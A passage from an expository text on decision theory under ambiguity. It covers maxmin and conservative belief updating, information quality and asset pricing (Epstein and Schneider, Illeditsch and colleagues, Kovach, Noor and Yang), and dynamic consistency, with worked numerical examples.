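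In other models the ambiguity grows. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* (Alexander Zimper, 2011) considers agents who have a single theory but do not fully trust it, like the pessimist for whom the probability of heads could still be almost anywhere between 0 and 1 after ten coin tosses. Under three standard updating rules, including the one that corresponds to updating every prior, more data make such an agent more sensitive to ambiguity. A fourth rule lets the agent learn the true probability, but only because the agent's attitude to ambiguity disappears after one round of updating. *The emergence of "fifty-fifty" probability judgments through Bayesian updating under ambiguity* (Zimper, 2012) uses the same kind of model to explain why some people keep answering "fifty-fifty" when asked for a probability, whatever they have observed.

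We could help separate these explanations from Epstein and Schneider's by finding someone who still prefers known odds after thousands of draws and convincing them that nobody has refilled the urn or will refill it. In Epstein and Schneider's model, the agent would then treat the whole record as evidence about the next draw, and the preference should largely vanish. In Zimper and Ma's model, the preference can remain because the agent already believed that the urn was fixed.

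## Working out the response to news of uncertain quality

An agent may have a settled opinion about a question but not know how far to trust a report about it. With the changing urns, the agent was also unsure how the next administrator would fill the urn. Doubt about reports matters by itself because people get much of their news from sources whose accuracy they can only guess. It also makes a maxmin agent respond differently to good and bad news.

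### A report that may be worthless

Suppose an agent thinks that a drug trial is equally likely to succeed or fail. An analyst then predicts the result. The analyst is right with probability a, whichever result is coming, but the agent knows only that a lies between 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and 0.9. Bayes' rule gives

P(success given a favourable report) = 0.5a / [0.5a + 0.5(1 − a)] = a

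P(success given an unfavourable report) = 1 − a

The probability of success therefore goes from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.5 to 0.9 after a favourable report, or 0.1 to 0.5 after an unfavourable one. This is another case of dilation. The table shows the values of bets that pay 10, for the maxmin agent and for a Bayesian who puts the analyst's accuracy at 0.7.

| Bet | Before | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
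|---|---|---|---|
| On success, maxmin | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| On failure, maxmin | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| On success, Bayesian | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| On failure, Bayesian | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Good news leaves the maxmin value of the bet on success unchanged, as with Kovach's signal that might be noise. But the report still changes the maxmin agent's preferences. The agent was indifferent between the two bets and now prefers to bet on success, because the value of the bet on failure has fallen sharply.

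The lowest accuracy the agent takes seriously determines how it responds to good news, and the highest determines how it responds to bad news. If the accuracy ran from 0.6 to 0.9, a favourable report would raise the value of the bet on success to 6, and an unfavourable one would still lower it to 1. If the accuracy ran from 0.5 to 0.7, good news would change nothing and bad news would lower the value only to 3. The value stays the same only if the agent thinks the report might be worthless. Discarding badly fitting priors makes no difference here, because every accuracy gave each report a probability of 1/2.

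More reports may not help either. Suppose ten analysts, whose accuracies may differ, report independently, nine favourably and one unfavourably. In the worst case the nine were guessing and the tenth is right 90 per cent of the time, so prior-by-prior updating leaves the bet on success worth 1. If the agent knows that all ten are equally accurate, the worst case is that they were all guessing, and the bet is worth 5. The Bayesian values it at 9.99 in either case. A likelihood test could now reject the worst-case theory with differing accuracies, because these reports were only about a hundredth as probable under that theory as under the best one.

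### Epstein and Schneider on bad news and asset prices

Epstein and Schneider applied this asymmetry to financial markets in *Ambiguity, Information Quality, and Asset Pricing* (2008). They worked out the argument in a 2004 draft with the same title, which distinguishes tangible information, such as past dividends, from intangible information, such as news reports. Statistical analysis can narrow down how reliable tangible information is, but it can do little to establish how reliable a news report is, so they treat only intangible information as ambiguous.

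In their simplest market, investors care only about an asset's expected payoff, not its risk. They agree on the distribution of the payoff, which has mean m, but they don't know how much noise the news contains. If s is the amount by which the news is better or worse than expected, Bayes' rule changes the expected payoff by k × s. The weight k is the variance of the payoff divided by the variance of payoff and noise together. Because the noise is ambiguous, k could be anything from k_low to k_high, and the price after the news is

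price = m + k_low × s if the news is good

price = m + k_high × s if the news is bad

Suppose the payoff has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and k ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. News 10 points better than expected raises the price to 102, and news 10 points worse lowers it to 94. A Bayesian with k = 0.4 would pay 104 after the good news and 96 after the bad news. If k_low were zero, good news would not change the price at all, as in the example of the analyst who might be guessing.

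Investors who foresee this response will pay less for the asset before any news arrives. In the drug example, an agent who must hold the bet on success until after the report expects it to be worth 5 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth 3 today. In the market example, Epstein and Schneider's formula gives a price of 96.4 before the news, while a risk-neutral Bayesian would pay 100. The difference of 3.6 is an ambiguity premium, the extra return investors require for holding an asset when they expect news about it to be hard to interpret. They require it even for news about one small company in a large portfolio. A share price may therefore fall after a merger announcement because investors expect confusing news, even if they don't think the merger is a bad idea.

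The asymmetry also makes very low returns more common than very high ones. Daily stock returns show this pattern, called negative skewness, and it is stronger among large companies and companies whose shares have recently risen. Epstein and Schneider suggest that such companies attract more media coverage of uncertain quality. That explanation fits their theory, but they infer it from the kind of company and do not measure what investors thought of the coverage.

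Epstein and Schneider apply their model in most detail to the American stock market after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Shares dropped when trading resumed on 17 September, kept falling for a week, and were back at their earlier level by 5 October. Epstein and Schneider assume that investors feared a permanent fall of half a percentage point in the annual growth rate and received 20 signals a day, each favourable or unfavourable. Growth had not in fact changed. The first week is therefore hard to explain with a Bayesian model, because accurate signals would rarely have been so unfavourable and inaccurate ones would not have moved prices so much.

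In the best-fitting ambiguity model, investors think a signal is right between 58 and 60.8 per cent of the time. They use the lower figure for good news and the higher one for bad news. Over many signals, this small difference makes the observed prices about 34 times as probable as under the best Bayesian model, in which every signal is right 56 per cent of the time.

The comparison covers a single episode. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that a Bayesian model with more pessimistic beliefs would produce the same prices. They reject it because it could not treat the signals as equally accurate whether or not growth had changed. This is a reason to find the ambiguity model more natural, but the prices alone can't show that investors were averse to ambiguity.

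### How investors can ignore bad news

In Epstein and Schneider's simplest market, bad news has a stronger effect than good news. Illeditsch, Ganguli and Condie (2021), in *Information Inertia*, showed that investors who dislike risk as well as ambiguity may not respond to some bad news at all. Their investor knows the distributions of an asset's payoff and of the signal, but knows only that the correlation ρ between the payoff and the signal lies between ρ_a and ρ_b. Both limits are above zero, so the investor is sure that the signal is informative.

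If the payoff has mean d and standard deviation σ, and the signal s is measured in standard deviations from what the investor expected, then

expected payoff after the signal = d + ρσs

remaining variance = σ²(1 − ρ²)

A higher correlation makes the investor revise the expected payoff further, and also leaves less risk. A Bayesian with a known correlation, facing a price p, buys

shares = (d + ρσs − p) / [rσ²(1 − ρ²)]

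where r measures aversion to risk. The ambiguity-averse investor updates under every correlation and chooses the holding θ with the best worst case:

max over θ of min over ρ of {(d + ρσs − p)θ − ½rθ²σ²(1 − ρ²)}

For example, suppose the mean payoff is 100, the standard deviation is 10, the price is 90 and r = 0.001. Without a signal, any investor with this risk aversion holds 100 shares. The ambiguity-averse investor knows only that the correlation lies between 0.4 and 0.8, while a Bayesian is sure that it is 0.6.

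| Signal | Bayesian's shares | Ambiguity-averse investor's shares | Worst-case correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 250 | 167 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 156 | 119 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 119 | 100 | 0.4 |
| −0.6 | 100 | 100 | 0.6 |
| −0.8 | 81 | 100 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 63 | 56 | 0.8 |
| −2 | −31 | 0 | makes no difference |
| −3 | −125 | −24 | 0.4 |

(A negative number is a short sale, which makes money if the asset does badly.)

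For every signal from −0.4 to −0.8, the ambiguity-averse investor holds the same 100 shares as without any signal. The investor fears both that the bad news is reliable, which would make the expected payoff low, and that it is unreliable, which would leave a lot of risk. As the news gets worse, the worst-case correlation rises, which lowers both the expected gain and the risk. At −0.6, the expected gain per share falls from 10 to 6.4 and the variance from 100 to 64. At −0.8, they are 3.6 and 36. The number of shares stays the same because it depends on the ratio of expected gain to variance, which does not change.

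The value of the holding does change. Without a signal, the 100 shares are worth as much to the investor as a sure gain of 500. That value falls to 420 after a signal of −0.4 and to 180 after a signal of −0.8. In the drug example, the value of a bet stayed the same. Here only the investor's best choice stays the same, so someone who looked only at the investor's trades would miss the fall in value.

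In general, the risky holding stays fixed for signals between −ρ_b and −ρ_a times the asset's Sharpe ratio, which is the expected gain divided by the standard deviation before the signal. In the example, the Sharpe ratio is 1. The holding also stays fixed, at zero, for signals from −1.25 to −2.5, but for a different reason. At a signal of −2, the expected payoff could be anything from 84 to 92, so buying at 90 might lose money on average, and so might selling short. Holding no shares hedges perfectly against this ambiguity, because the investor's wealth then doesn't depend on the correlation.

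To model the market as a whole, Illeditsch and colleagues consider a typical investor who must end up holding the available supply. If the supply in the example is 100 shares, the price is 95.6 after a signal of +1 and 88.4 after a signal of −1, but exactly 90 for every signal from −0.4 to −0.8. The width of this range of signals is proportional to the investor's risk aversion. A risk-neutral investor doesn't care how much risk is left, so nothing offsets the fear of a low expected payoff, and the range disappears. It also disappears when the news affects only one small company, because a diversified investor hardly cares about the remaining risk.

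The exact balance depends on the assumptions. Illeditsch and colleagues find that the price responds weakly to moderately bad news, rather than not at all, if some investors are Bayesians, if payoffs are skewed, or if investors give the worst case less than full weight.

### Why the two models disagree about bad news

Making investors in the second model risk neutral reproduces Epstein and Schneider's result. With a mean payoff of 100, the price would rise by 4 for each standard deviation of good news and fall by 8 for each standard deviation of bad news. The models' results differ because only one model includes investors' aversion to the risk that remains after the news.

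After good news, an unreliable signal means both a smaller rise in the expected payoff and more remaining risk, so the investor assumes the lowest correlation between the signal and the payoff. The investor responds weakly, but still responds unless that correlation is zero. After moderately bad news, the investor fears a low payoff if the signal is reliable and more remaining risk if it is not, and the holding stays the same. After worse news, the fear of a low payoff outweighs the fear of risk, and the investor responds strongly, as in Epstein and Schneider's market.

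If the lowest correlation were zero, the two kinds of insensitivity would cover one continuous range of news. The investor in the example would hold 100 shares after any good news and after bad news down to −0.8. An agent who thinks a source might be worthless can therefore keep the same position after a wide range of reports and still react sharply to a very bad one.

### Ignoring prices and ignoring news

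An investor can also fail to respond to a change in price. *Ambiguous Information, Portfolio Inertia, and Excess Volatility* (Illeditsch, 2011) showed that this can happen after surprising news, even if trading is free. *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* (Epstein and Schneider, 2010) explains the mechanism with a simplified version in which an unknown quantity raises both an asset's expected return and its risk. The investor faces this situation after bad news of uncertain precision, since less precise bad news means both a better expected payoff and more remaining risk.

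Suppose an asset's expected return above the riskless rate is μ + x and its variance is 0.04 + 4x, with x between 0 and 0.03. An ambiguity-averse investor with less than half their wealth in the asset fears a low x because the return would be poor, while one with more than half fears a high x because the risk would be great. At exactly half, the two effects of x cancel. The investor therefore keeps half their wealth in the asset for any μ from 2 to 5 per cent. Over the same range, a Bayesian who puts x at 0.015 would raise their share from 35 to 65 per cent. A fall in the asset's price raises μ, so the price can fall a good deal before the ambiguity-averse investor buys more.

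The two kinds of inertia have opposite effects on the market. If investors don't respond to prices, the price may have to change a lot after a small piece of news before they will hold all the shares, and Illeditsch finds that small shocks can cause drastic price changes. If investors don't respond to news, the price doesn't move when it should. Neither kind of inertia occurs in models that replace the worst case with a smooth average over the possible probabilities, because investors in those models always adjust a little.

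So far everyone has seen the same news. In *The pricing effects of ambiguous private information* (Condie and Ganguli, 2017), only some investors receive a signal, and the others try to infer it from the price. The informed investors know that the signal may be biased, but not in which direction. Suppose an asset's average payoff is 100, the signal is as precise as what the investors already knew, and the bias could be up to 6 either way. An informed investor who sees a signal of 90 puts the expected payoff between 92 and 98. If the price is 95, the investor wants neither to own the asset nor to sell it short, so they sell any shares they have. At that price, they would do the same after any signal from 84 to 96.

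The uninformed investors then can't tell from the price which of these signals arrived. This can happen even if only a small fraction of the market is ambiguity averse, as long as the others will hold all the shares for a smaller premium than the informed investors would require. Condie and Ganguli show that the price also jumps when a signal falls just outside the hidden range, because the uninformed investors then learn exactly what it was. An unchanged price therefore doesn't mean that nobody has learned anything.

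### What the market evidence can show

Illeditsch and colleagues estimate how often investors would ignore news by treating the dividend-price ratio as a signal of future stock returns. They base the range of possible correlations between the two on the statistical uncertainty in 84 observations. With the widest range they consider, a 99 per cent confidence interval, investors would leave their shareholdings unchanged after 8 to 20 per cent of bad signals. Half of all signals are bad, so even if the model were exactly right, complete inertia would follow only 4 to 10 per cent of all signals.

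Their main evidence is the drift in share prices after earnings announcements. When a company's profits are better or worse than expected, its share price tends to keep moving in the same direction for some time, as if investors had not responded fully at first. Their model can produce this drift. In the example above, a market of Bayesians who knew the correlation was 0.6 would price the asset at 91.2 after a signal of −0.4 and at 88.8 after a signal of −0.8. The ambiguity-averse market sets a price of 90 in both cases, so later returns are lower after the worse news. The weak response to good news adds to the drift.

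The drift is weak evidence for ambiguity aversion, because investors who underestimated how informative announcements are would also cause it. But the ambiguity model predicts more drift when there is more risk and more ambiguity, and none when the news concerns only one company. Illeditsch and colleagues cite findings consistent with these predictions. Hui and Yeung found that prices drifted after analysts revised their forecasts because of industry-wide news, but not when the news was specific to one company. Other studies found more drift when analysts disagreed more, fewer analysts followed the company, or its accounts were of lower quality.

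The finding about industry-wide news is the most useful of these because it is less obvious and the model predicts it for a specific reason, but inattentive investors could produce the same pattern if they followed individual companies more closely than industries. The other findings are less able to distinguish between the explanations. For example, a company that few analysts follow is harder to understand, but investors also follow it less closely, and its shares may cost more to trade.

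Illeditsch and colleagues also point out that many households rarely trade, especially those with less wealth, education or financial knowledge. Other research associates these traits with ambiguity aversion. These households also need the most effort to follow the news, and a fixed trading cost takes the largest share of their portfolios. Illeditsch and colleagues concede that direct evidence for their mechanism is hard to find because trades prompted by news are hard to separate from trades prompted by price changes. They also note that ambiguity-averse investors may trade a lot when prices change.

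Ambiguity aversion doesn't always predict little trading either. *Trading Ambiguity*, by Mukerji, Ozsoylev and Tallon, argues that earnings announcements often lead to heavy trading with little change in price because some investors are more averse to ambiguity than others. If one version of the theory fits low trading and another fits high trading, we can't tell from the amount of trading whether investors are averse to ambiguity.

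Trading costs also have problems as an explanation. Epstein and Schneider cite Vissing-Jorgensen, who argued that a fixed yearly cost can't explain why some wealthy Americans own no shares, since the cost would be trivial for them. Ambiguity might explain their choice, but so might inattention, distrust or habit.

The explanations differ more clearly in what would make an investor respond. Someone who overlooked the news should react when an adviser points it out, and someone deterred by the cost of trading should react when trading becomes free. Neither change would lead an investor to trade if they have read the news but don't know how far to trust it. That investor needs evidence about the source, such as a long record of its past forecasts, and may then trade on the earlier news.

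## Giving the news only partial weight

The investor who holds back because a source may be worthless is responding to a doubt about the source. Kovach's conservative updating describes an agent who hears the news, works out what Bayes' rule implies, and then moves only part of the way there. The new belief is a weighted average:

new belief = δ × old belief + (1 − δ) × Bayesian update

The weight δ is the agent's degree of conservatism. When δ is 0, the agent updates by Bayes' rule, and when δ is 1, it ignores the news. This rule is unrelated to partial Bayesian updating, which is Kovach's threshold rule for sets of priors.

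Suppose a single-prior agent thinks a ball is equally likely to be black, red or yellow, then learns that it is not yellow. With δ = 1/2, the agent raises the probabilities of black and red from 1/3 to 5/12 each and lowers the probability of yellow to 1/6. A Bayesian would raise black and red to 1/2 each and lower yellow to 0. The agent would therefore still pay up to 1.67 for a bet that pays 10 if the ball is yellow. This is the oddest feature of conservative updating. Under all the updating rules for sets of priors in the earlier sections, a bet on something the news has ruled out is worth nothing.

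### Coal and alternative energy

Kovach derives the formula from a condition called Dynamic Conservatism. Write f ≿ g if the agent likes act f at least as much as act g before the news, and f ≿_A g if it does so after learning A. Let fAg be the plan that pays f if A occurs and g if it does not. The condition is

if f ≿ g and fAg ≿ g, then f ≿_A g

and if both of the first two preferences are strict, so is the third. A Bayesian satisfies a stronger condition, dynamic consistency, under which fAg ≿ g is enough by itself.

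Kovach's example is someone who favours coal power but concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change is occurring. This person then learns of the scientific consensus that it is. A Bayesian would switch to alternative energy. Dynamic Conservatism allows the person to stay with coal, because their initial preference conflicts with their preference conditional on the news. It does not allow someone who favoured alternative energy from the start, and who agrees that it is better if climate change is occurring, to switch to coal after learning of the consensus.

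Suppose coal is worth 4 if climate change is occurring and 8 if it is not, while alternative energy is worth 7 and 5. If the person gives climate change a probability of 0.3, coal is worth 6.8 and alternative energy 5.6. The plan "alternative energy if climate change is occurring, coal otherwise" is worth 7.7, so the person concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change were occurring. After learning that it is occurring, a conservative person who keeps weight δ on the old belief gives it a probability of 1 − 0.7δ. Alternative energy is better only if this probability exceeds 1/2, so the person stays with coal whenever δ is above 5/7.

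Kovach's theorem covers an agent who maximises expected utility both before and after the news. Such an agent satisfies Dynamic Conservatism exactly when its beliefs follow the weighted-average formula. The formula implies the condition because if act f is better than act g under both the old belief and the Bayesian update, it is also better under every average of the two. Conversely, if the new belief did not lie on the line between the old belief and the update, some act f would be better than some act g under both of those beliefs but worse under the new one, which would violate the condition. The agent's choices also determine δ, provided the agent gave both the event and its opposite some chance before the news.

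Kovach compares the agent to two selves, one that never learns and one that is Bayesian. The condition requires the agent to do what both selves want when they agree. It does not specify what happens when they disagree, but the theorem shows that the compromise must be an average.

### How much conservatism keeps a bet in place

In Kovach's two-signal example, the agent wants to know whether R or its opposite, B, is true, and will see a signal, r or b. The agent starts with a joint prior over the truth and the signal.

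| | Signal r | Signal b |
|---|---|---|
| R is true | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| B is true | 1/8 | 2/8 |

The prior probability of R is 5/8. Bayes' rule raises it to 4/5 after r and lowers it to 1/3 after b. After b, the conservative agent's probability of R is

δ × 5/8 + (1 − δ) × 1/3 = 1/3 + (7/24)δ

This is more than 1/2 when δ exceeds 4/7, in which case the agent still prefers a bet on R to a bet on B. The table gives the value of a bet that pays 10 if R is true.

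| δ | After r | After b | Preferred bet after b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3.33 | B |
| 1/2 | 7.13 | 4.79 | B |
| 4/7 | 7 | 5 | either |
| 3/4 | 6.69 | 5.52 | R |
| 1 | 6.25 | 6.25 | R |

With δ = 3/4, the agent keeps its preference for R, but the value of the bet falls from 6.25 to 5.52. Unless δ is 1, a conservative agent changes its price whenever a Bayesian with the same prior would, and in the same direction. The maxmin agents who updated every prior, however, could keep the same price. An unchanged price is therefore poor evidence of conservatism, and a price that moves less than a Bayesian's would is better evidence.

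The most direct way to measure δ is to price a bet on an event that the news has ruled out. In the example with equal thirds, the bet on yellow was worth 10/3 before the report and is worth δ × 10/3 after it, so dividing the second price by the first gives δ. Kovach also gives a condition, Weak Consequentialism, under which δ is the same for all news. It requires that if two reports both rule out an event C, the agent is equally willing to bet on C after either. When this condition holds, a few questions are enough to measure how conservative somebody is, and a single well-chosen price can rank people. For example, after learning that the ball is not yellow, a Bayesian would pay the full 10 for a bet that it is not yellow, while an agent with δ = 1/2 would pay 8.33.

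### When the weight depends on the news

In the general theorem, δ can differ between events, and Kovach uses this to connect conservatism with several biases that psychologists usually treat separately. The agent in the two-signal example initially leans towards R. If δ is larger after b than after r, the agent shows confirmation bias, because it is slower to accept evidence against its opinion than evidence for it.

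Suppose δ is 1/4 after r and 3/4 after b. The probability of R then rises to 0.76 after r but falls only to 0.55 after b. The agent expects r with probability 5/8, so its new belief will average 0.68, and the unequal weights push it above the 0.625 it started with. A constant δ, which is plain conservatism, would slow the agent's updating but keep the average equal to the prior, as it is for a Bayesian.

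Kovach also characterises a more general version, in which δ is lower for news the agent thought more likely. If δ is instead lower for good news than for bad, experimenters call the pattern the good news–bad news effect. If it is lower for signals that resemble the hypothesis they support, the agent is using a form of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging probability by similarity. But when every event can have its own δ, the theory rules out little besides over-reaction and movement in the wrong direction, so we can't learn much about which bias is at work from a single choice after a single report.

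### Bias or distrust?

The formula leaves open why the agent gives weight to its old belief. In the thesis chapter where the idea began, Kovach suggests that the agent may suspect a trick or worry that the experimenter misread the ball's colour. On this reading, 1 − δ measures the agent's confidence in the information, and it is sensible to pay something for a bet on yellow even after hearing "not yellow".

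Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, work this idea out for an agent who uses Bayes' rule throughout. The agent has been told how a source produces its signals, but puts only probability τ on that account and the rest on some other process. If the other process is pure noise, the agent's new belief is again an average of the old belief and the ordinary Bayesian update. The weight on the old belief after signal s is

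δ(s) = (1 − τ)n(s) / [τq(s) + (1 − τ)n(s)]

where q(s) is the probability of the signal if the account is true and n(s) its probability under noise.

In the two-signal example, q is 5/8 for r and 3/8 for b. If the noise produces each signal half the time and τ is 1/2, then δ is 4/9 after r and 4/7 after b. After b, the agent is therefore indifferent between the two bets, and with any less trust it would stay with R. The weight δ is larger after b because b was less expected, which makes the agent more suspicious of the source. An unbiased agent can therefore stick to its first opinion and respond more weakly to contrary evidence.

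Noor and Yang propose a way to distinguish distrust from other departures from Bayes' rule. If b becomes a tenth as likely as before under both R and B, it still favours B by the same ratio, so an agent who fully trusts the source responds as before, as does a conservative agent with a constant δ. For the distrustful agent with τ = 1/2, if noise still produces b half the time, δ rises to 0.93 and the probability of R stays at 0.60. Noor and Yang compare a text message from a relative asking for money with the same message from a work acquaintance, which is so unlikely that the natural conclusion is that it's a scam. They prove that the agent underreacts to surprises in this way exactly when the process it suspects is uninformative.

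Defending an unchanged preference as distrust risks counting the same doubts twice. The table of prior probabilities in Kovach's example already contains the agent's view of how accurate the signals are. If that view includes every doubt about the source, the Bayesian update already accounts for those doubts, and putting extra weight on the old belief counts them again. The defence works only if the doubt is about something the table leaves out, such as whether the signal really was b. It is also hard to refute from choices alone. *Inertial Updating with General Information* finds that any updating rule meeting a weak condition is Bayesian under some account of the messages, and conservative updating with δ below 1 meets that condition.

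### Conservatism with a set of priors

Kovach extends the theory to agents with several priors by allowing preferences to be incomplete. The agent prefers f to g only if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior, and it does not rank the two acts when the priors disagree. Dynamic Conservatism then gives a looser result than with a single prior. The new set of beliefs must lie inside the convex hull of the old set and its prior-by-prior updates, so each new belief is a mixture of old beliefs and Bayesian updates. Prior-by-prior updating and keeping the old set unchanged are both special cases.

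The new set can also be larger than the old one. Suppose the agent in the two-signal example starts with the single prior but is unsure how much weight the signal deserves, so it considers every δ from 0 to 1. After r, the probability of R ranges from 5/8 to 4/5, and if the agent now judges bets by their worst case, the bet on R keeps its value of 6.25. After b, the probability of R ranges from 1/3 to 5/8. The bet on R is then worth 3.33 and the bet on B 3.75, so the agent, which faced no ambiguity before the signal, now shows ambiguity aversion by preferring a sure 5 to either bet.

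Kovach also applies one fixed δ to the earlier example, in which two priors disagree only about whether the signal is noise. After good news, the worst-case value of the bet on R stays at 0.6x for any δ. After bad news, it falls to 0.5x if δ is 1/2, instead of 0.4x without conservatism. Conservatism therefore reduces the fall after bad news but has no effect after good news, because the worst case already keeps the value from rising.

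The three-colour urn shows that this theory differs substantially from simply keeping every prior. Let f be the bet on red or yellow, g the bet on black or yellow, and A the report "not yellow". Before the report, the maxmin agent values f at 20/3 and g at 10/3, so it strictly prefers f. The plan fAg pays the same as f if the ball is black (0) or red (10), and the same as g if it is yellow (10). These payoffs match f's, so the agent also strictly prefers fAg to g. Dynamic Conservatism then requires a strict preference for f after the report. But prior-by-prior updating lowers the value of f to 0 and leaves g at 10/3, so the agent prefers g and violates the condition.

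This does not contradict the theorem for sets of priors. Under any prior that gives red a probability below 1/3, g has a higher expected utility than f. Because the priors don't all agree that f is better, the condition on unanimous preferences does not apply to this pair. The maxmin rule creates the violation by turning disagreement among the priors into a definite ranking. An agent who uses maximum likelihood keeps its preference for f but breaks the condition with the bets on black and red, because its ranking of them reverses.

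The following values apply if the maxmin agent instead mixes each prior with its own update, using the same δ for every prior.

| Act | Before the report | After, δ = 0 | After, δ = 1/2 | After, δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Bet on red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 6.67 | 0 | 3.33 | 5 |

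The last value is 20δ/3, so the agent keeps both of its original rankings if δ is above 1/2. To keep them, it must continue to give weight to a colour that the report has ruled out. This means doubting the report a good deal, even though it is true in the example.

### Agents who know they will underreact

*An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating* (Epstein, 2006), an earlier theory of biased updating, describes an agent who knows in advance that it will not follow Bayes' rule and plans accordingly. Its three-period model borrows from Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, in which people may prefer fewer options because some are hard to resist. *Non-Bayesian updating* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2008) extends the model to an unlimited number of periods.

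Their agent begins with a view of what each possible observation would mean, formed at a distance and regarded as correct. Once an observation arrives, the agent feels tempted to read it differently. Resisting is costly, so the agent settles on a compromise between the two readings. For an agent learning about an unknown parameter, one version of the rule is

next belief = (1 − κ) × Bayesian update of current belief + κ × current belief

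which has the same form as Kovach's, with κ in place of δ. A negative κ can represent overreaction. Kovach's general rule can't accommodate this, because a negative δ would give excluded states a negative probability.

The two theories rely on different evidence. Kovach compares an agent's choices before and after the news and assumes nothing about whether the agent foresees its own conservatism. Epstein and colleagues look at earlier choices between menus of options, where a self-aware agent reveals its bias by wanting to limit its later choices. In the two-signal example, an agent with a degree of conservatism above 4/7 will bet on R whatever signal it sees, which is worth 6.25 in advance. Betting on R after r and on B after b would be worth 7.5. If the agent foresees its own reluctance, it should be willing to pay up to 1.25 to have someone else place the bet according to the signal. An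 agent that distrusts the signal wouldn't pay this, because it doesn't think the signal should be followed. Offering commitment could therefore help to distinguish an agent that regrets its conservatism from one that stands by its doubts about the signal.

Epstein and colleagues also report that agents who underreact discover the true process with probability one if they see enough observations, while agents who overreact may become certain of something false. Suppose the signals in the two-signal example are independent given the truth, and the agent sees a run of b signals. Under their rule, an agent with κ = 3/4 switches to betting on B after two signals and one with κ = 0.9 after five, while a Bayesian switches after one. More evidence of the same kind should therefore eventually change the preference of somebody who is merely underreacting.

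That reassurance depends on κ not varying with the latest observation. Suppose that B is true but the agent, who would like R to be true, gives every r its full Bayesian effect and every b only a tenth. When the agent is already nearly certain of R, each r cuts its remaining doubt to about 0.42 of what it was, and each b multiplies the doubt by about 1.23. On average there are two b signals for every r, and together the three reduce the doubt by more than a third. The agent's confidence in R also recovers from low levels, so in the long run it becomes convinced of R, even though R is false. With κ = 0.9 after both signals, the same three signals would raise the doubt by over 40 per cent, and the agent would eventually learn the truth, though slowly.

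### Moving to the nearest acceptable belief

In a third approach, the agent accepts the news completely but is still reluctant to change its beliefs. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) describes an agent that considers all the probability distributions that give the learned event a probability of 1, and adopts the one closest to its old belief. The measure of closeness is subjective. One family of distance measures, which includes a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reproduces Bayes' rule whenever the event had positive probability. Ordinary straight-line distance does not, because it divides the probability of the ruled-out states equally among the remaining states.

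This kind of inertia differs from conservatism when, for example, three states have probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 and the agent learns that the first is false.

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Bayes' rule | 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Closest by straight-line distance | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Conservative updating, δ = 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

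The last two agents would pay similar amounts for a bet on the second state, 6.5 and 6.1, and both would seem hesitant compared with a Bayesian. A bet on the first state distinguishes them, because only the conservative agent would pay anything for it. Dominiak and colleagues also offer a weighted version, which averages the old belief with the closest acceptable one. Its special cases include Kovach's rule, where δ is the same for every event, and Epstein's rules for agents biased towards their priors.

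The approaches also differ on news the agent had thought impossible, for which Bayes' rule is undefined. Kovach notes that if Dynamic Conservatism also covered such events, the agent would ignore them completely and none of its preferences would change. An agent with inertial beliefs must change its belief, because the old one is not among the acceptable ones.

*Inertial Updating with General Information* applies the same idea to news about probabilities, such as "the treatment helped in 80 per cent of cases" or "between 30 and 50 of the 100 balls are green". The news again determines a set of acceptable distributions, and the agent adopts the one nearest its old belief, or keeps the old belief if it is already in the set. Someone who gives green a probability of 0.45 keeps that belief after the report about the balls and still values a bet that pays 10 on green at 4.5. Someone who started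 at 0.6 moves to 0.5 under any of the distance measures that agree with Bayes' rule.

Whether the unmoved agent has missed something depends on how it arrived at 0.45. A Bayesian might have reached that figure by treating every number of green balls from 0 to 90 as equally likely. The report excludes more of the high numbers than the low ones, so for this agent the value of the bet falls to 4. An agent who had only the single figure cannot calculate such a change. The paper's main argument for its model is that people often lack the detailed prior that a Bayesian calculation needs, and in those cases keeping a belief that fits the news is at least not a miscalculation.

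The same principle looks worse when interested parties supply the possibilities. In the paper's model of competing narratives, two senders each propose a probability distribution, and the receiver adopts the one closer to what it already believed. One sender tells the truth. The other, whose interests lie closer to the receiver's existing opinion, distorts the truth in that direction, and the receiver adopts its distribution. In one example, the receiver initially expects a quantity to be 0.32, and the true expectation is 0.40. After hearing both senders, the receiver settles on about 0.35. (The paper gives 0.327, but the probabilities printed there do not add up to one.) By its own standard the receiver has accepted the information it was given, but it has moved less than halfway to the true value, which one of the senders gave it.

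## Keeping later choices in line with earlier plans

So far, the main standard for judging an agent's response to news has been how a Bayesian would respond to the same news. Another standard is the agent's own earlier plans, and by that standard an agent can look both stubborn and fickle after a single update. In the three-colour urn, an agent that updates every prior after the report "not yellow" still prefers black to red, but reverses its earlier preference for "red or yellow" over "black or yellow".

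The reversal matters when the agent chooses in stages. Suppose a yellow ball pays 10 automatically. If the ball is not yellow, the agent is told so and then chooses whether to win 10 on black or on red. Planning to choose red is equivalent to betting on "red or yellow", which is worth 6.67, so the agent initially plans to choose red. Once it hears "not yellow", it chooses black instead.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show how such an agent can waste money. Suppose it can take the bet "black or yellow" for free, or pay a fee of 0.5 to enter the staged bet. It expects to choose red, so it values the staged bet at 6.67 − 0.5 = 6.17 and pays the fee. If the ball is not yellow, it then switches to black. Whatever the colour of the ball, it receives what the free bet would have paid, minus the 0.5 fee.

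### Two principles that conflict

A Bayesian agent satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires that the plan the agent judged best before the news is still the one it judges best afterwards. Consequentialism requires that its choice after the news depends only on what can still happen, and not on payoffs in states the news has ruled out or on options the agent has already passed up.

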